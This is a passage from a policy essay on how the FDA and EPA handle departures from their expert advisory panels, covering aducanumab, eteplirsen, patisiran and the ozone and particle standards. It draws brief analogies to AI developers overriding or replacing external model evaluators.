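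### Dunn's memorandum to the chair

On the day of the approval, Dunn explained it to the panel's chair, Nathan Fountain, in a memorandum of under two pages, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease* (Dunn, 2021). Sending it was more than the law required.

Dunn began by accurately reporting the fourth vote as ten against and one uncertain, and he attributed the result to the conflict between the two trials. He did not argue that the panel had misread the trials, and he conceded that the conflict left uncertainty about the drug's benefit. He also acknowledged that the panel had "not directly discussed" accelerated approval because the meeting had concentrated on clinical benefit.

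The new ground for approval rested on two claims. The first, that aducanumab reduces amyloid plaque, was not in much doubt, and Dunn said there was substantial evidence for it. The second, that this reduction is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, was highly contentious, and Dunn stated it as a conclusion without giving any evidence. He mentioned "differing viewpoints" inside and outside the agency but not that the head of the statistics office had opposed the approval. He also did not report the panel's other three votes, including the 5-0-6 result that bore most directly on his argument. *Insights into FDA's decision to approve Biogen's Aduhelm* (Byrne, 2021) reports that the statistics head's opposition became public on June 22, when the FDA released internal memos.

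The memorandum's timing mattered more than these omissions. Dunn used it to tell Fountain what the FDA had done that day, so nothing the panel said in reply could affect the decision. Biogen had known about the change of route for forty days. If Dunn had sent a draft in late April and asked for comments, the panel could at least have said whether it found the second step convincing.

### The FDA's case for approval

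In July, Dunn and colleagues set out the agency's fuller argument. They said the FDA agreed with the panel that the trials were not enough on their own to demonstrate a benefit, but argued that Congress had created accelerated approval for exactly this situation. The law requires that the surrogate be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, which is a lower bar than proof. Alzheimer's destroys brain function that patients cannot get back, so waiting several years for a third trial would have harmed patients if the drug worked. Many patients and families had told the agency that they would accept some uncertainty in exchange for earlier access.

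They also had scientific reasons for trusting the surrogate. Aducanumab had cleared plaque in all three trials, and groups that lost more plaque tended to decline less. Several earlier antibodies against amyloid had failed to help patients, but those drugs had removed little or no plaque. Two newer ones, lecanemab and donanemab, removed much more and had shown signs of clinical benefit. Some of those results came out only after the panel met, which is a legitimate reason to depart from the panel's advice but an equally good reason to consult it again.

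The FDA's statisticians, however, had found little or no correlation in EMERGE between how much plaque a patient lost and how that patient fared. The agency's pharmacologists answered that a relationship can be clear across groups but not visible in individuals. In its own guidance on Alzheimer's drugs, last issued in 2018, the FDA had found "no sufficiently reliable evidence" that an effect on such markers would predict a benefit, which supported the statisticians. Later trials did not settle the question for the whole class of drugs. In the autumn of 2022, a large trial of lecanemab succeeded, but two trials of gantenerumab, another antibody against amyloid, failed.

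In the two large trials, 41% of patients on aducanumab had brain swelling or bleeding, compared with 10% on placebo. About three-quarters of those cases caused no symptoms.

A reasonable official could have approved aducanumab on this evidence. Competent people disagreed about whether the surrogate was good enough, which was a hard scientific question. That is a strong argument that the FDA should have asked the panel, which had already studied the data and included specialists in neurology, statistics and drug approval.

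### What happened to the drug

Three members of the committee resigned within days. ChemDiv's *Third member of FDA expert panel exits amid Alzheimer's drug flap* names them as Joel Perlmutter, David Knopman and Aaron Kesselheim. Knopman had not voted in November because he was recused. Kesselheim, a Harvard specialist in drug regulation, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent US history". The resignations attracted attention but had no legal effect on the approval.

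The FDA had approved aducanumab for anyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had enrolled only people at an early stage. Some Biogen staff had worried that such a broad label would damage the company's credibility, but Biogen had decided not to contest it. Complaints of confusion from doctors and patients led the company to ask for narrower wording in July 2021, and the FDA agreed.

The Cleveland Clinic and Mount Sinai then declined to administer aducanumab, the Department of Veterans Affairs left it off its list of medicines, and several private insurers refused to pay for it. Biogen had projected peak sales of up to $18 billion a year, but its 2021 revenue from the drug was $3 million, equal to the price of a year's treatment for about 54 people at the launch price of $56,000.

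In April 2022, Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, decided to pay for aducanumab only for patients in approved studies. Biogen had expected Medicare to cover more than 85% of the drug's target patients, so the decision removed most of the remaining market. Within a month, the company was dismantling its sales operation. It withdrew the drug in January 2024, according to AJMC (2025), a managed-care journal.

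These bodies could act because each had a separate decision to make. An FDA approval allows a company to sell a drug but does not oblige a hospital to stock it or an insurer to pay for it. The panel's vote did not bind the FDA, but it probably helped these bodies by giving them a public expert view to set against the agency's. On the day of the approval, Craven cited health-policy researchers who listed the panel's concerns among the reasons for Medicare to review the drug. Medicare's decision had such a large effect partly because most Alzheimer's patients are old enough to be covered by it. A drug for younger patients would have faced many separate insurers, and no single one could have blocked its access to the market.

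The FDA never used the check it had built into the approval. Accelerated approval requires a further trial to confirm that the drug helps patients, and the agency gave Biogen until August 2029 to finish it. The drug was off the market more than five years before then.

The official inquiries came too late to affect aducanumab, and they dealt mainly with procedure. After eighteen months, the House committees recommended that the FDA record its contacts with companies, set rules for joint briefing documents and update its Alzheimer's guidance. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) then reviewed 24 accelerated approvals, and *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) listed aducanumab's as one of three that raised concerns. The inspector general urged the FDA to keep better records and to set criteria for sending more such applications to an internal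 council on accelerated approval. The FDA accepted the first recommendation and rejected the second, according to BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025). None of these recommendations would have required the FDA to return to an outside panel after changing the basis for a decision.

### Accepting a finding and changing the question

The FDA could approve aducanumab without disagreeing with its panel, though most rules about overrides assume that the decision-maker disagrees with the experts. The panel had found that the trials did not show that the drug helps patients. The agency asked instead whether clearing plaque is reasonably likely to help them, so the panel's negative answer no longer prevented approval. This second question was also one of prediction, the kind on which the case for deferring to an expert panel is strongest.

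A duty to give reasons would not have prevented the approval. Dunn gave reasons, and his memorandum would probably have satisfied a comply-or-explain rule. Even a rule that presumed the panel's findings correct might have failed, because the FDA could have truthfully told a reviewing court that it had accepted all of them.

One remedy is to require an agency that wants to rely on a factual claim its experts have not considered to send them the claim first and wait a fixed time for an answer. This is a form of return for reconsideration, and it leaves the agency free to decide as it likes afterward. The rule should not forbid the agency from changing its grounds, because the law offered several routes to approval and a negative vote on one did not settle the others. The drawback is delay, which matters for patients with a progressive disease. In this case, six weeks passed between the April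 briefing and the announcement, which was enough time for written comments, if not for a full public meeting.

AI developers would have at least as many questions to choose from. If an external evaluator found that a model had crossed a capability threshold for hacking, the developer could accept the finding and release the model anyway, arguing that new safeguards will stop misuse or that competitors already sell something as capable. Either claim might be correct. But the evaluator may never have tested the safeguards, and a rule that applies only when the developer disputes the finding would not require anyone to test them.

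## Eteplirsen and patisiran: overrides in opposite directions

In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, after a panel had voted against it. In 2023 it refused to approve patisiran for a form of heart disease after a panel had voted for it. With aducanumab, the agency had accepted its panel's finding but based its decision on a different question. The official who approved eteplirsen disagreed with the panel's majority and her own scientists about the evidence itself, and the FDA published the argument.

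### Twelve boys and a 7-6 vote

Duchenne muscular dystrophy affects about one boy in 3,600. Mutations in a single gene leave muscle cells with almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects them from the strain of contraction. Fat and collagen gradually replace the muscle, and patients die of heart or lung failure, some in their teens and most before 40. Eteplirsen makes cells skip one section of the gene's instructions so that they can read the rest and produce a shortened dystrophin, similar to the protein in people with Becker muscular dystrophy, a milder disease. About 13% of Duchenne patients have mutations that the drug can target.

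Sarepta, the maker of eteplirsen, enrolled 12 boys in its main trial. Eight received the drug and four a placebo for 24 weeks, then all 12 received the drug. Eteplirsen did not improve the main measure, how far the boys could walk in six minutes, at 24 weeks or at 48. Sarepta had at first reported that 50 to 60% of muscle fibres stained positive for dystrophin, but staining counts a fibre as positive however little of the protein it contains. When the amount of dystrophin was measured after three and a half years of treatment, it averaged 0.93% of the normal level. The FDA had already rejected another Duchenne drug tested in three randomized trials with 290 patients, according to *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*.

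The panel met on April 25, 2016, with more than 50 people registered to speak. It voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval, the route that relies on a surrogate measure. It also voted 7 to 3, with three abstentions, that the clinical results were not substantial evidence that the drug works. Physicians on the panel worried about the trial's controls (Brennan, 2016, *FDA Panel Votes Against Approval for Sarepta DMD Drug*). The consumer representative and the two patient representatives cast three of the six votes for accelerated approval.

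### Janet Woodcock and the review staff

Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, had leaned towards approving eteplirsen since 2014. Nine days after the vote, she told the staff that she intended to approve it, though she had not yet seen their draft reviews. This account comes from *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016), a memo by the agency's acting chief scientist.

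Senior staff urged Woodcock to wait for an analysis of muscle samples from a second trial. On June 3 she wrote to Sarepta that the FDA expected to approve the drug within four business days if the samples showed a "meaningful increase" in dystrophin. The samples came from 12 patients, whose average dystrophin level rose by 0.22% to 0.32% of normal, depending on how the analysts treated readings too low to measure. The increase was statistically significant, but only one patient gained more than 1%. Woodcock accepted that the result was disappointing but did not change her decision.

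By this point both sides agreed that dystrophin was the right thing to measure and that the drug increased it slightly. They disagreed about whether so small an increase was "reasonably likely" to help patients, as the law requires. Ellis Unger, whose office would normally have made the decision, compared the increase to clearing 1/32 of an inch from ten inches of snow. Some experts had proposed about 10% of normal dystrophin levels as the minimum for a measurable benefit. Unger argued that a trace of an enzyme might still be useful, but that dystrophin is a structural protein, so the body needs more of it.

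Woodcock reviewed nine published studies in her decision memo and found no such threshold. Laboratories measured dystrophin in different ways, and researchers had found levels between 3 and 10% in both mild and severe cases. The benefit did not have to be large, since an extra six months of walking would matter a great deal to a boy and his family. She also found that, among boys who could still walk, those with more dystrophin had declined less on a scale of movement ability.

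Unger agreed that the laboratory methods were not comparable, but drew the opposite conclusion. He reasoned that if Sarepta's numbers could not be related to earlier research, nobody could say they predicted a benefit. The dispute was largely about which side the uncertainty should count against, and more biochemistry would not have settled that.

Some of Woodcock's reasons had no bearing on the scientific question of whether the protein helps. She told the FDA's internal dispute board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized" and that without approval it could not afford to go on studying eteplirsen and similar drugs. That is a respectable reason for a decision, but the law did not let her approve the drug on that ground alone, so an official who found it persuasive had a motive to judge the scientific standard met. Borio did not accuse her of this, and wrote that Woodcock firmly believed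 her scientific conclusion was correct.

### An appeal that did not reach the science

Unger appealed on July 18. The dispute board, which Borio chaired, could examine only whether he had been able to state his case and whether Woodcock had considered the evidence. It found that both had happened, and Unger had conceded there had been enough discussion. But the board was troubled by how early and heavily Woodcock had been involved. It also observed that only Woodcock had reviewed the scientific disagreement, and that she had "resolved the conflict in her own favor". The board urged the commissioner, Robert Califf, to review the science himself or convene an expert panel to do so. Borio added that, in her own opinion, the data did not support approval.

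On September 16 Califf deferred to Woodcock. According to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval* (Exondys 51 is the drug's brand name), he said that he had no technical expertise beyond what the people already involved had, and that the record contained adequate evidence for her conclusion. BioCentury's *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision* (2016) reported his later explanation that he "didn't think a political appointee should be delving into individual product decisions". That is a sound general rule because it keeps politics out of drug approvals, but in this case it let one party to the dispute decide it. An expert panel would have kept the decision away from both political appointees and the parties to the dispute. The advisory committee was an obvious candidate because it had voted before Sarepta submitted the results from the second trial's muscle samples.

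### What publishing the dissent added

The FDA released the main documents soon after the approval, including Woodcock's reasons, Unger's appeal and Borio's memo. From the vote alone, an outsider would have concluded that the agency had overruled a one-vote majority of its advisers. The documents showed that the review team had also unanimously opposed approval, with the support of the statistics and pharmacology offices. Readers could check the argument because Unger had quoted Woodcock's claims and answered each one. Five years later, the FDA's memo to the chair of the aducanumab panel gave readers much less to check, because it stated the contested step without evidence.

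Publication may also have limited the decision's value as a precedent. Unger feared that the FDA could now approve any drug for a rare disease on the centre director's judgment alone. CQ Roll Call reported that John Jenkins, the head of the new-drugs office, had sided with Unger and publicly resisted the idea that other drugs would get through the same way. In his own memo, Califf called for a 2013 paper that had raised families' hopes to be corrected or retracted, according to BioSpace's *Saga Continues for Sarepta as FDA Head Calls for Retraction of ‘Misleading’*.

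None of this changed the outcome, and the published record understates the dissent because it omits objections that people gave up making. One reviewer told the dispute board that Woodcock's draft memo relied on research the reviewer knew well and contained arguments the team had never seen. The reviewer did not respond, believing that Woodcock had already decided. Only three people commented on the draft, and only Jenkins challenged its substance.

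Public exposure of the eteplirsen dispute did not prevent a similar one. In 2023 the FDA approved Elevidys, a Sarepta gene therapy for Duchenne, again on the basis of a protein in muscle samples. Agency staff doubted the link between that protein and any benefit to patients, according to documents described by BioPharma Dive.

### What later trials showed

The second trial eventually treated 79 boys for 96 weeks, and dystrophin reached 0.63% of normal, according to *FDA-approved antisense oligonucleotide therapies for duchenne muscular dystrophy*. The trial's planned control group was unusable because those boys had mutations that cause the disease to progress differently. The researchers instead compared the treated boys with records of untreated patients from outside the trial, and found that the treated boys lost walking distance and lung function more slowly. This gives Woodcock's side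 some support, but boys who enter trials may differ from other patients in their care and in how fast they decline.

*Recalibrating Therapeutic Priorities for Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy* estimates that drugs of this type preserve walking for another 1.5 to 1.8 years, less than steroids achieve alone. That estimate assumes the drugs restore 1 to 10% of normal dystrophin, which is more than eteplirsen restored on average. European regulators have largely refused to approve drugs of this class.

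Unger had predicted that eteplirsen would probably stay on the market indefinitely whether or not anyone confirmed that it worked. RAPS reported that the FDA required a further trial as a condition of approval. Ten years later, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *This Pittsburgh man with a rare form of muscular dystrophy is bucking* (2026) profiled Billy Ellsworth, a patient on the drug who was doing better than the odds suggested. His case shows why patients value the drug, though how he would have fared without it is unknown.

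### Patisiran: a favourable vote from doubtful experts

Patisiran was already on sale for nerve damage caused by transthyretin amyloidosis, a disease in which a misfolded protein builds up in the organs. Its maker, Alnylam, wanted to sell it for the heart disease that the same protein causes. The company had one main trial, which compared the drug with placebo for 12 months. FDA staff told the panel that the effects were small and "may not be detectable by patients", as BioSpace's *Alnylam Wins Adcomm’s Support for Heart Disease Drug Despite FDA Concerns* reported.

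On September 13, 2023, the panel voted 9 to 3 that patisiran's benefits outweighed its risks. FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Cardiovascular and Renal Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023) reports that even the members who voted yes generally found the vote difficult and could not definitively conclude that the benefit was meaningful to patients. They gave weight to a "light wind" in the drug's favour because they saw no serious risks. The three who voted no thought the effect too small to matter. Many members found the results hard to interpret because the trial had capped the number of patients taking tafamidis, an approved treatment, and most of the benefit had appeared in people who were not taking it.

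In October the FDA refused to approve the new use. According to Alnylam (2023), the agency cited insufficient evidence of a clinically meaningful effect and found no problem with safety, trial conduct or manufacturing.

The FDA therefore refused approval because of a doubt that most of the panel seems to have shared. The panel voted in favor because the FDA had asked whether benefits outweighed risks, and a member who thought the benefit was small but the risk even smaller could honestly answer yes. The panel discussed whether the effect was meaningful but did not vote on it. If it had, it might well have voted no, and the refusal would count as agreement with the panel.

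Karlin-Smith (2023), in *Alnylam's Complete Response Is Classic Example Of FDA-Advisory Committee Disagreement*, treated the refusal as typical because the FDA's disagreements with its panels more often go against the company. That is true of new drugs in the first year after a vote but not over longer periods. Alnylam was seeking approval for a new use of patisiran, an existing drug, and Daval and colleagues found only six disagreements over such requests in twelve years, three in each direction.

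In both cases, the size of the panel's majority is a poor measure of how much the FDA disagreed with the panel. The eteplirsen panel split almost evenly, but the FDA disagreed with the majority on the central scientific question. The agency and the patisiran panel interpreted the evidence in much the same way, even though that vote was lopsided.

### Overriding a warning and overriding a clearance

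The FDA overrode a warning about eteplirsen and a clearance of patisiran. Overriding a correct warning exposes people to a useless or harmful product, while overriding a correct clearance makes them wait for a good one. There are reasons to make warnings harder to override.

A wrongful refusal is usually easier to correct than a wrongful approval, since the agency can approve the drug later on better data. Unger wrote in 2016 that the FDA had never managed to take a drug off the market for a company's failure to confirm its benefit after accelerated approval. The agency has since asked for the withdrawal of two cancer uses of atezolizumab, against its panel's advice, so withdrawal is more achievable than he suggested. A refusal also gives the company a reason to run a better trial. After an approval, patients have less reason to join a trial, and Unger expected few to give up eteplirsen to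 test a stronger successor.

Political pressure can also be lopsided. Unger received 2,792 emails urging approval, and the review team joined Woodcock in between six and twelve meetings with patient groups. Future patients who might receive a weak drug, or miss a better one because of it, do not lobby the agency. Making warnings harder to override would partly offset this imbalance.

Patients have a serious reply, which Woodcock put to the panel. She said that regulators work hard to avoid approving an ineffective drug but often give little thought to rejecting one that works, a mistake that mostly harms patients. A boy with Duchenne does not regain lost muscle, and he may lose the ability to walk during a two-year delay. The delay may never end if a small company runs out of money after a refusal. In a July 2016 letter published by UCLA (2016), Duchenne specialists told Woodcock that the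 evidence was sufficient for accelerated approval and objected to the wait.

This reply is strongest where patients have no alternative. It is weaker for patisiran because tafamidis was available, although some panel members thought patisiran might help people who could not tolerate tafamidis. The reply does not justify letting an official alone overrule a warning in either case, but it does show that any extra check has to be quick. The eteplirsen appeal took two months and produced no independent review of the science, which an expert panel could probably have provided in that time. Unger also suggested reducing the harm of waiting by letting patients have the drug at cost while Sarepta tested higher doses.

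An official who overrides a clearance could face a lighter duty and would only have to publish the reasons and say what further evidence would change the decision. Even that would have improved on the patisiran case, where the public learned the FDA's reasons from the company whose application the agency had rejected.

An AI version of this rule would require a developer to get a prompt second opinion before releasing a model that its evaluator had found over a capability threshold. The developer could still hold back a cleared model for any reason. Most people waiting for a general-purpose model would not lose anything as irreplaceable as the ability to walk, but patients could fairly raise Woodcock's objection if the model were likely to speed up the search for treatments.

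## The EPA's duty to explain when it departs from its air-quality science panel

Unlike the FDA, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must publish its reasons when it sets national air pollution limits that depart in any important way from the advice of its outside science panel. Opponents can ask a court to examine those reasons.

### The committee and the statute

The Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, requires the EPA to set two limits for widespread pollutants such as ozone. The primary standard protects public health with "an adequate margin of safety". The secondary standard protects public welfare, which includes crops, forests, visibility and property. Each standard must be "requisite", which the Supreme Court has interpreted as sufficient but not more than necessary. The EPA may not consider the cost of meeting the standards when it sets them. It is supposed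 to review them every five years, though it has sometimes finished a review only after being sued.

Congress created the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) in 1977 to independently review the EPA's air-quality standards and the science behind them. The EPA's administrator appoints its seven members. Section 109(d)(2) of the Clean Air Act requires the committee to conduct this review every five years and recommend any changes it considers appropriate.

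When the EPA proposes a standard, section 307(d) requires it to set out or summarise the committee's relevant findings, recommendations and comments. If the proposal "differs in any important respect" from a recommendation, the agency must explain why, and the final rule needs an explanation too. Because the EPA must first give its reasons with the proposal, the committee can respond before the rule is final. In March 2006 the committee objected to a proposed limit on fine particles, seven months before the EPA issued the final rule.

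Lazarus's column *NAAQS* (2013), named for the abbreviation of the national air standards, calls this duty one of environmental law's "signature statutory innovations". Judges are normally reluctant to second-guess an expert agency on science, but the duty gives them a second expert opinion to compare with the agency's. The House report on the 1977 law shows that Congress expected courts to use that opinion.

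### What the judges examine

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, hears challenges to the national air standards. It can reject a standard as arbitrary, but it does not choose a better one. In *State of Mississippi v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013), the judges wrote that it was not their job to "referee battles among experts". They check whether the agency considered the relevant evidence, drew a conclusion that follows rationally from it, and responded to its science committee.

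Courts also hold the agency to the reasons it gave when it made its decision. In *American Farm Bureau Federation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2009), the D.C. Circuit disregarded an argument that the EPA had first made in its legal brief. The court applied the same rule to the science panel's letter of protest, which it would not consider because the letter had arrived after the administrator signed the final rule.

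In the 2013 case, several states and environmental groups challenged the ozone standard as too weak, while Mississippi and industry groups challenged it as too strict. The court rejected the industry challenge partly because the committee had unanimously supported a lower limit. An agency is therefore in a much safer legal position when it agrees with its committee, which gives it a reason to want a committee that shares its views.

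### The 2008 ozone standard

In 2006 the primary limit on ozone was 0.08 parts per million (ppm), averaged over eight hours. That October, the committee's ozone panel of 23 scientists unanimously advised lowering it to between 0.060 and 0.070 ppm. The committee wrote again in March 2007 that "overwhelming scientific evidence" supported a limit no higher than 0.070. The EPA agreed that 0.08 was too high, but in March 2008 it set the limit at 0.075.

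The dispute was about how ozone affects people at levels below 0.08 ppm. The most direct evidence came from experiments by William Adams, who exposed groups of 30 healthy volunteers to ozone and measured their lung function. He tested 0.08 and 0.06 ppm but nothing in between. At 0.06 ppm, no more than six people lost 10% or more of their lung function, a loss that the EPA considers harmful to people with asthma. The panel took this result seriously because children and people with asthma react more strongly than healthy adults. But one panel member called the number of data points "pitiful", and another thought the changes might be normal variation. The EPA also had more than 250 population studies, some of which linked ozone to illness at levels well below 0.075 ppm. It doubted whether ozone alone, rather than the mix of pollutants in the air, caused the illness at those levels.

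The EPA disputed the panel's interpretation of particular studies and described the panel's recommendation as a mixture of science and policy. It argued that a limit below 0.075 ppm would bring significant further benefits only if ozone still caused harm at levels well below those at which experiments had clearly shown it, and said it was "not prepared to make these assumptions".

The court distinguished two ways of departing from the committee's advice. An agency that disputes the committee's science must give a sound scientific reason, which judges can check against the evidence. An agency that accepts the science may still choose a different number on policy grounds, for example because it would tolerate a slightly higher risk. It must explain that choice too, but judges will ask only whether it was arbitrary. The size of the safety margin is a policy question.

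Uncertainty is harder to classify because it raises both a scientific question, whether the evidence is thin, and a policy question, what to do if it is. The EPA had referred to declining certainty below 0.075 without making a specific finding about 0.070. The court wrote that this failure would have been "unacceptable" if the committee had concluded that harm was likely at 0.070.

But the committee had not clearly reached that conclusion. In its letters, it did not say whether members expected people to be harmed at 0.070 or simply thought anything higher was not cautious enough, and it acknowledged that it was uncertain what level would be fully protective. The court therefore treated the disagreement as one between two policy judgements and deferred to the EPA's. Lazarus thought the agency had won "by the thinnest of margins".

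The ruling is hard for scientists to follow, because a recommendation that includes a margin of safety will nearly always combine evidence with caution. But the committee could have stated the level at which it thought harm was likely separately from the extra margin it advised. An external evaluator of AI models could likewise report its findings separately from its advice. A developer can dismiss advice not to release a model as a policy opinion, but it must address the evidence behind a finding that the model completed a specified cyberattack.

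The EPA lost on the secondary standard. Ozone's damage to plants builds up over a growing season, so all but one of the panel's members wanted a separate limit on seasonal exposure. The panel suggested a limit between 7 and 15 ppm-hours, a unit of cumulative exposure. The EPA agreed that a seasonal measure made the most biological sense, but it made the secondary standard identical to the primary one. It argued that almost no county would meet the new primary standard but fail a seasonal limit of 21 ppm-hours. That limit was above the panel's range, and the EPA never said it was low enough to protect plants. The court sent the standard back because the EPA had compared two limits without deciding how much protection was needed.

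### Fine particles and an explanation that failed

The 2009 case concerned particles up to 2.5 micrometres across, which come mainly from burning fuel and are associated with heart and lung disease. In 2006 the EPA cut the daily limit from 65 to 35 micrograms per cubic metre but left the annual limit at 15. The committee had recommended an annual limit of 13 to 14. It relied partly on studies from Phoenix, Santa Clara County in California, and eight Canadian cities, which found that short-term exposure harmed health even where the annual average was below 15.

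The EPA first claimed that its approach was consistent with the committee's advice. The court rejected this claim because the committee had directly opposed keeping the limit at 15. The agency also said that it did not dispute the committee's account of the short-term studies but thought it "more appropriate" to use them only for the daily limit. The court found that the EPA had not adequately explained this change from 1997, when it used short-term studies to set the annual limit.

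The new daily limit was also a poor substitute. The committee had warned that some cities had fairly dirty air all year but rarely exceeded 35 micrograms on one day, so the daily limit would do little for them. The EPA predicted that measures to reduce pollution on the worst days would also clean the air on ordinary days, as had happened in Philadelphia and Los Angeles. But the improvement in those cities had probably come from controls on other pollutants, and the agency could not explain why controls on fine particles would have the same effect. The D.C. Circuit also thought the EPA had discounted two studies of children's lungs too hastily. The court sent the annual limit back for reconsideration.

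Like the FDA with aducanumab, the EPA had accepted its experts' reading of the evidence but applied it to a different question. Because the EPA's committee had also recommended a numerical limit, the law required the agency to explain why it rejected that limit.

### Reasons that pass and reasons that fail

In 2015 the EPA lowered both ozone standards to 0.070 ppm. In *Murray Energy Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2019), the D.C. Circuit again upheld the primary standard and sent the secondary one back to the agency.

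This time the committee separated science from policy in its letter. It said that the scientific evidence supported a range of 0.060 to 0.070 ppm and acknowledged that choosing a level within that range was a policy judgement. It then added, as "policy advice", that the EPA should set the level below 0.070 ppm. The court held that the agency could decline this advice because the level it chose was within the scientific range.

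The result is debatable, since the same letter reported "substantial scientific certainty" of several adverse effects at 0.070. That looks very much like the conclusion that the court said in 2013 the EPA would have to answer on scientific grounds. The EPA partly answered it by estimating that the new standard would nearly eliminate repeated exposures at that level among school-age children who were breathing hard.

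The disputes over the secondary standard were more detailed, and the court went through them one at a time.

| Committee's advice on plants | What the EPA did | Court's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Consider limiting trees' growth loss to 2% a year, because a study of aspen showed that small losses accumulate | Rejected the 2% target, pointing out that the aspen had lost over 20% each year, not 21% over seven years | Passed: the committee had misread the study |
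| Data on cottonwood trees had received "too much emphasis", though the committee's own figures used them | Left the cottonwood data out | Passed: the committee's advice was unclear |
| A growth loss of 6% in a single year is "unacceptably high" | Averaged exposure over three years | Failed: an average can hide one very damaging year |
| Reducing visible leaf damage requires a limit of 10 ppm-hours | Set no target for leaf damage, citing uncertainty | Failed: the EPA did not explain why it could not choose any level |

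Courts usually accept the EPA's reason for departing from the committee's advice if it identifies a specific weakness in the evidence, such as the misread aspen study or the small number of volunteers in Adams's experiments. They also accept an openly stated judgement about how much risk to tolerate, as long as it is compatible with the committee's scientific conclusions. The agency has more freedom when the committee's advice is ambiguous.

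When the committee has reached a conclusion from the same data, the EPA cannot reject it just by citing uncertainty and must explain why the evidence cannot support the committee's confidence. In an earlier case about acid rain, the court accepted the EPA's decision not to set a standard because the agency had explained its doubts in great detail and the committee had shared them. The EPA has failed to meet this duty when it dismissed relevant studies as beside the point without saying why, and when it compared its choice only with the least protective alternative.

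Failing to meet this duty has little immediate effect on the agency. In both 2009 and 2013 the court left the inadequate standards in force while the EPA reconsidered, because striking them down would have removed the protection they provided. An agency can therefore keep a weak standard for years while opponents challenge its reasons. The three rulings came roughly two, five and four years after the decisions they reviewed, though the 2013 case was on hold for part of that time while the EPA considered revising the 2008 ozone standard early. President Obama told the agency to stop that effort in 2011. A frontier AI developer could replace a model several times before a court working at that pace ruled on it.

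### Replacing the committee instead of overriding it

The EPA must give an explanation only when it disagrees with its committee, whose members the administrator appoints. An administrator who expects unwelcome advice can therefore replace the advisers and may never need to override them. A sympathetic committee can also be valuable in court. Foley Hoag's *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026), a law-firm commentary, overstates this value when it calls agreement with the committee "both a necessary and sufficient condition to surviving judicial review", since the 2008 ozone standard survived without that agreement.

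Christopher Frey, a critic of the first Trump administration's changes to the committee, had chaired both the committee and its previous ozone panel. In *Public Comment on the Review of the Ozone National Ambient Air Quality* (Frey, 2020), he reported that the EPA replaced all seven members within one year, removing leading scientists, some of whom held EPA research grants. A federal court later struck down the policy behind those appointments, but the appointees were still serving when Frey wrote in August 2020.

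The agency also reduced the help available to the new members. For four decades, the committee had worked with review panels that added 15 experts on average. Administrator Andrew Wheeler decided not to form one for ozone, saying that this would streamline the process. He instead named a pool of outside experts to support the particle and ozone reviews (EPA, *Administrator Wheeler Announces New CASAC Member, Pool of NAAQS Subject Matter Experts*, 2019). According to Frey, these experts could answer members' written questions but could not deliberate with them. The committee had no epidemiologist and no specialist in ozone's effects on plants, although the court had just sent the plant standard back to the agency.

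The reconstituted committee, chaired by the consultant Tony Cox, concluded that the 0.070 ppm primary standard was adequate. Its predecessor had advised a lower one. The two committees reviewed the evidence several years apart, so the new appointments may not fully explain the change. Because the new committee supported the standard, the EPA could keep it without departing from its advisers' view. If the earlier committee had repeated its advice, the EPA would have had to publish reasons for keeping the standard and defend them in court.

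In 2021 President Biden's EPA administrator, Michael Regan, also dismissed the whole committee, which The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees* called an unusual step. Two of the members returned when he named a new committee in June. E&E News' *Zeldin rebuilds Science Advisory Board* reports that Regan said the change would "reverse deficiencies" in the earlier appointments. EPA (2021) presented the new members as part of an effort to restore science at the agency.

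On January 28, 2025, days into President Trump's second term, acting administrator James Payne dismissed everyone again (Reilly 2025, *EPA fires science advisers*). Regan had made his latest appointments four months earlier, ahead of another review of the ozone standard (Reilly 2024, *Regan appoints researchers to EPA advisory panels*). Payne called the move a "reset" and invited the dismissed members to reapply. Internal emails later showed that officials had given almost no written explanation for the dismissals, even to one another (Reilly 2025, *‘Do what y’all need to do’*).

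The new administrator, Lee Zeldin, named replacements on March 9, 2026, more than thirteen months later. EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory* (2026) lists Cox as chair again, along with two state regulators, a statistician, and employees of the steelmaker Nucor and the chemical company Orion Engineered Carbons. The law requires one member to be a physician. That seat had gone to lung and heart specialists and others who had studied air pollution, but Zeldin gave it to Brian Joondeph, an ophthalmologist and political commentator (Joselow (2026)).

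The EPA defended resetting the committees as a way to reverse their "politicization" under Biden. Zeldin promised rigorous, independent advice and said that the two state officials would give the EPA's partners in regulation a stronger voice. The National Association of Scholars also supported the appointments. Its *NAS Welcomes EPA Appointments to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee* described Cox and another new member, Stanley Young, as eminent figures, but acknowledged that both were associated with the group. It also described Young's removal from a related EPA board in 2021 as of "dubious legality".

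Some of this is persuasive. State regulators have to carry out the standards and may notice practical problems that academics miss. If one administration had filled the committee with allies, its successor would have a legitimate reason to restore some balance. That would justify replacing particular members for stated reasons, or appointing different people as terms ended, but it would not justify an administration of either party in dismissing all seven at once without finding fault with any member's work.

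The EPA can also avoid most of the scrutiny that an override receives by replacing the committee. When the agency rejects a recommendation on ozone, it has to address the science, and a court can compare its argument with the studies. It can dismiss the members who made the recommendation just by announcing a reset. An AI developer that hires its own external evaluator could likewise remove that evaluator with little scrutiny by not renewing the contract.

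Repeatedly replacing the committee's members may eventually make it less useful to the agency. Frey argued that courts should not defer to the 2020 committee, and Foley Hoag suggests that judges may start to question the objectivity of boards that change with each administration. Former members have formed an Independent Clean Air Scientific Advisory Group to do the same work with support from two nonprofits, according to E&E News' *Dismissed EPA science advisers reconvene under nonprofits*. The group can publish its own recommendations, but the EPA's special duty to explain departures applies only to the official committee's advice.

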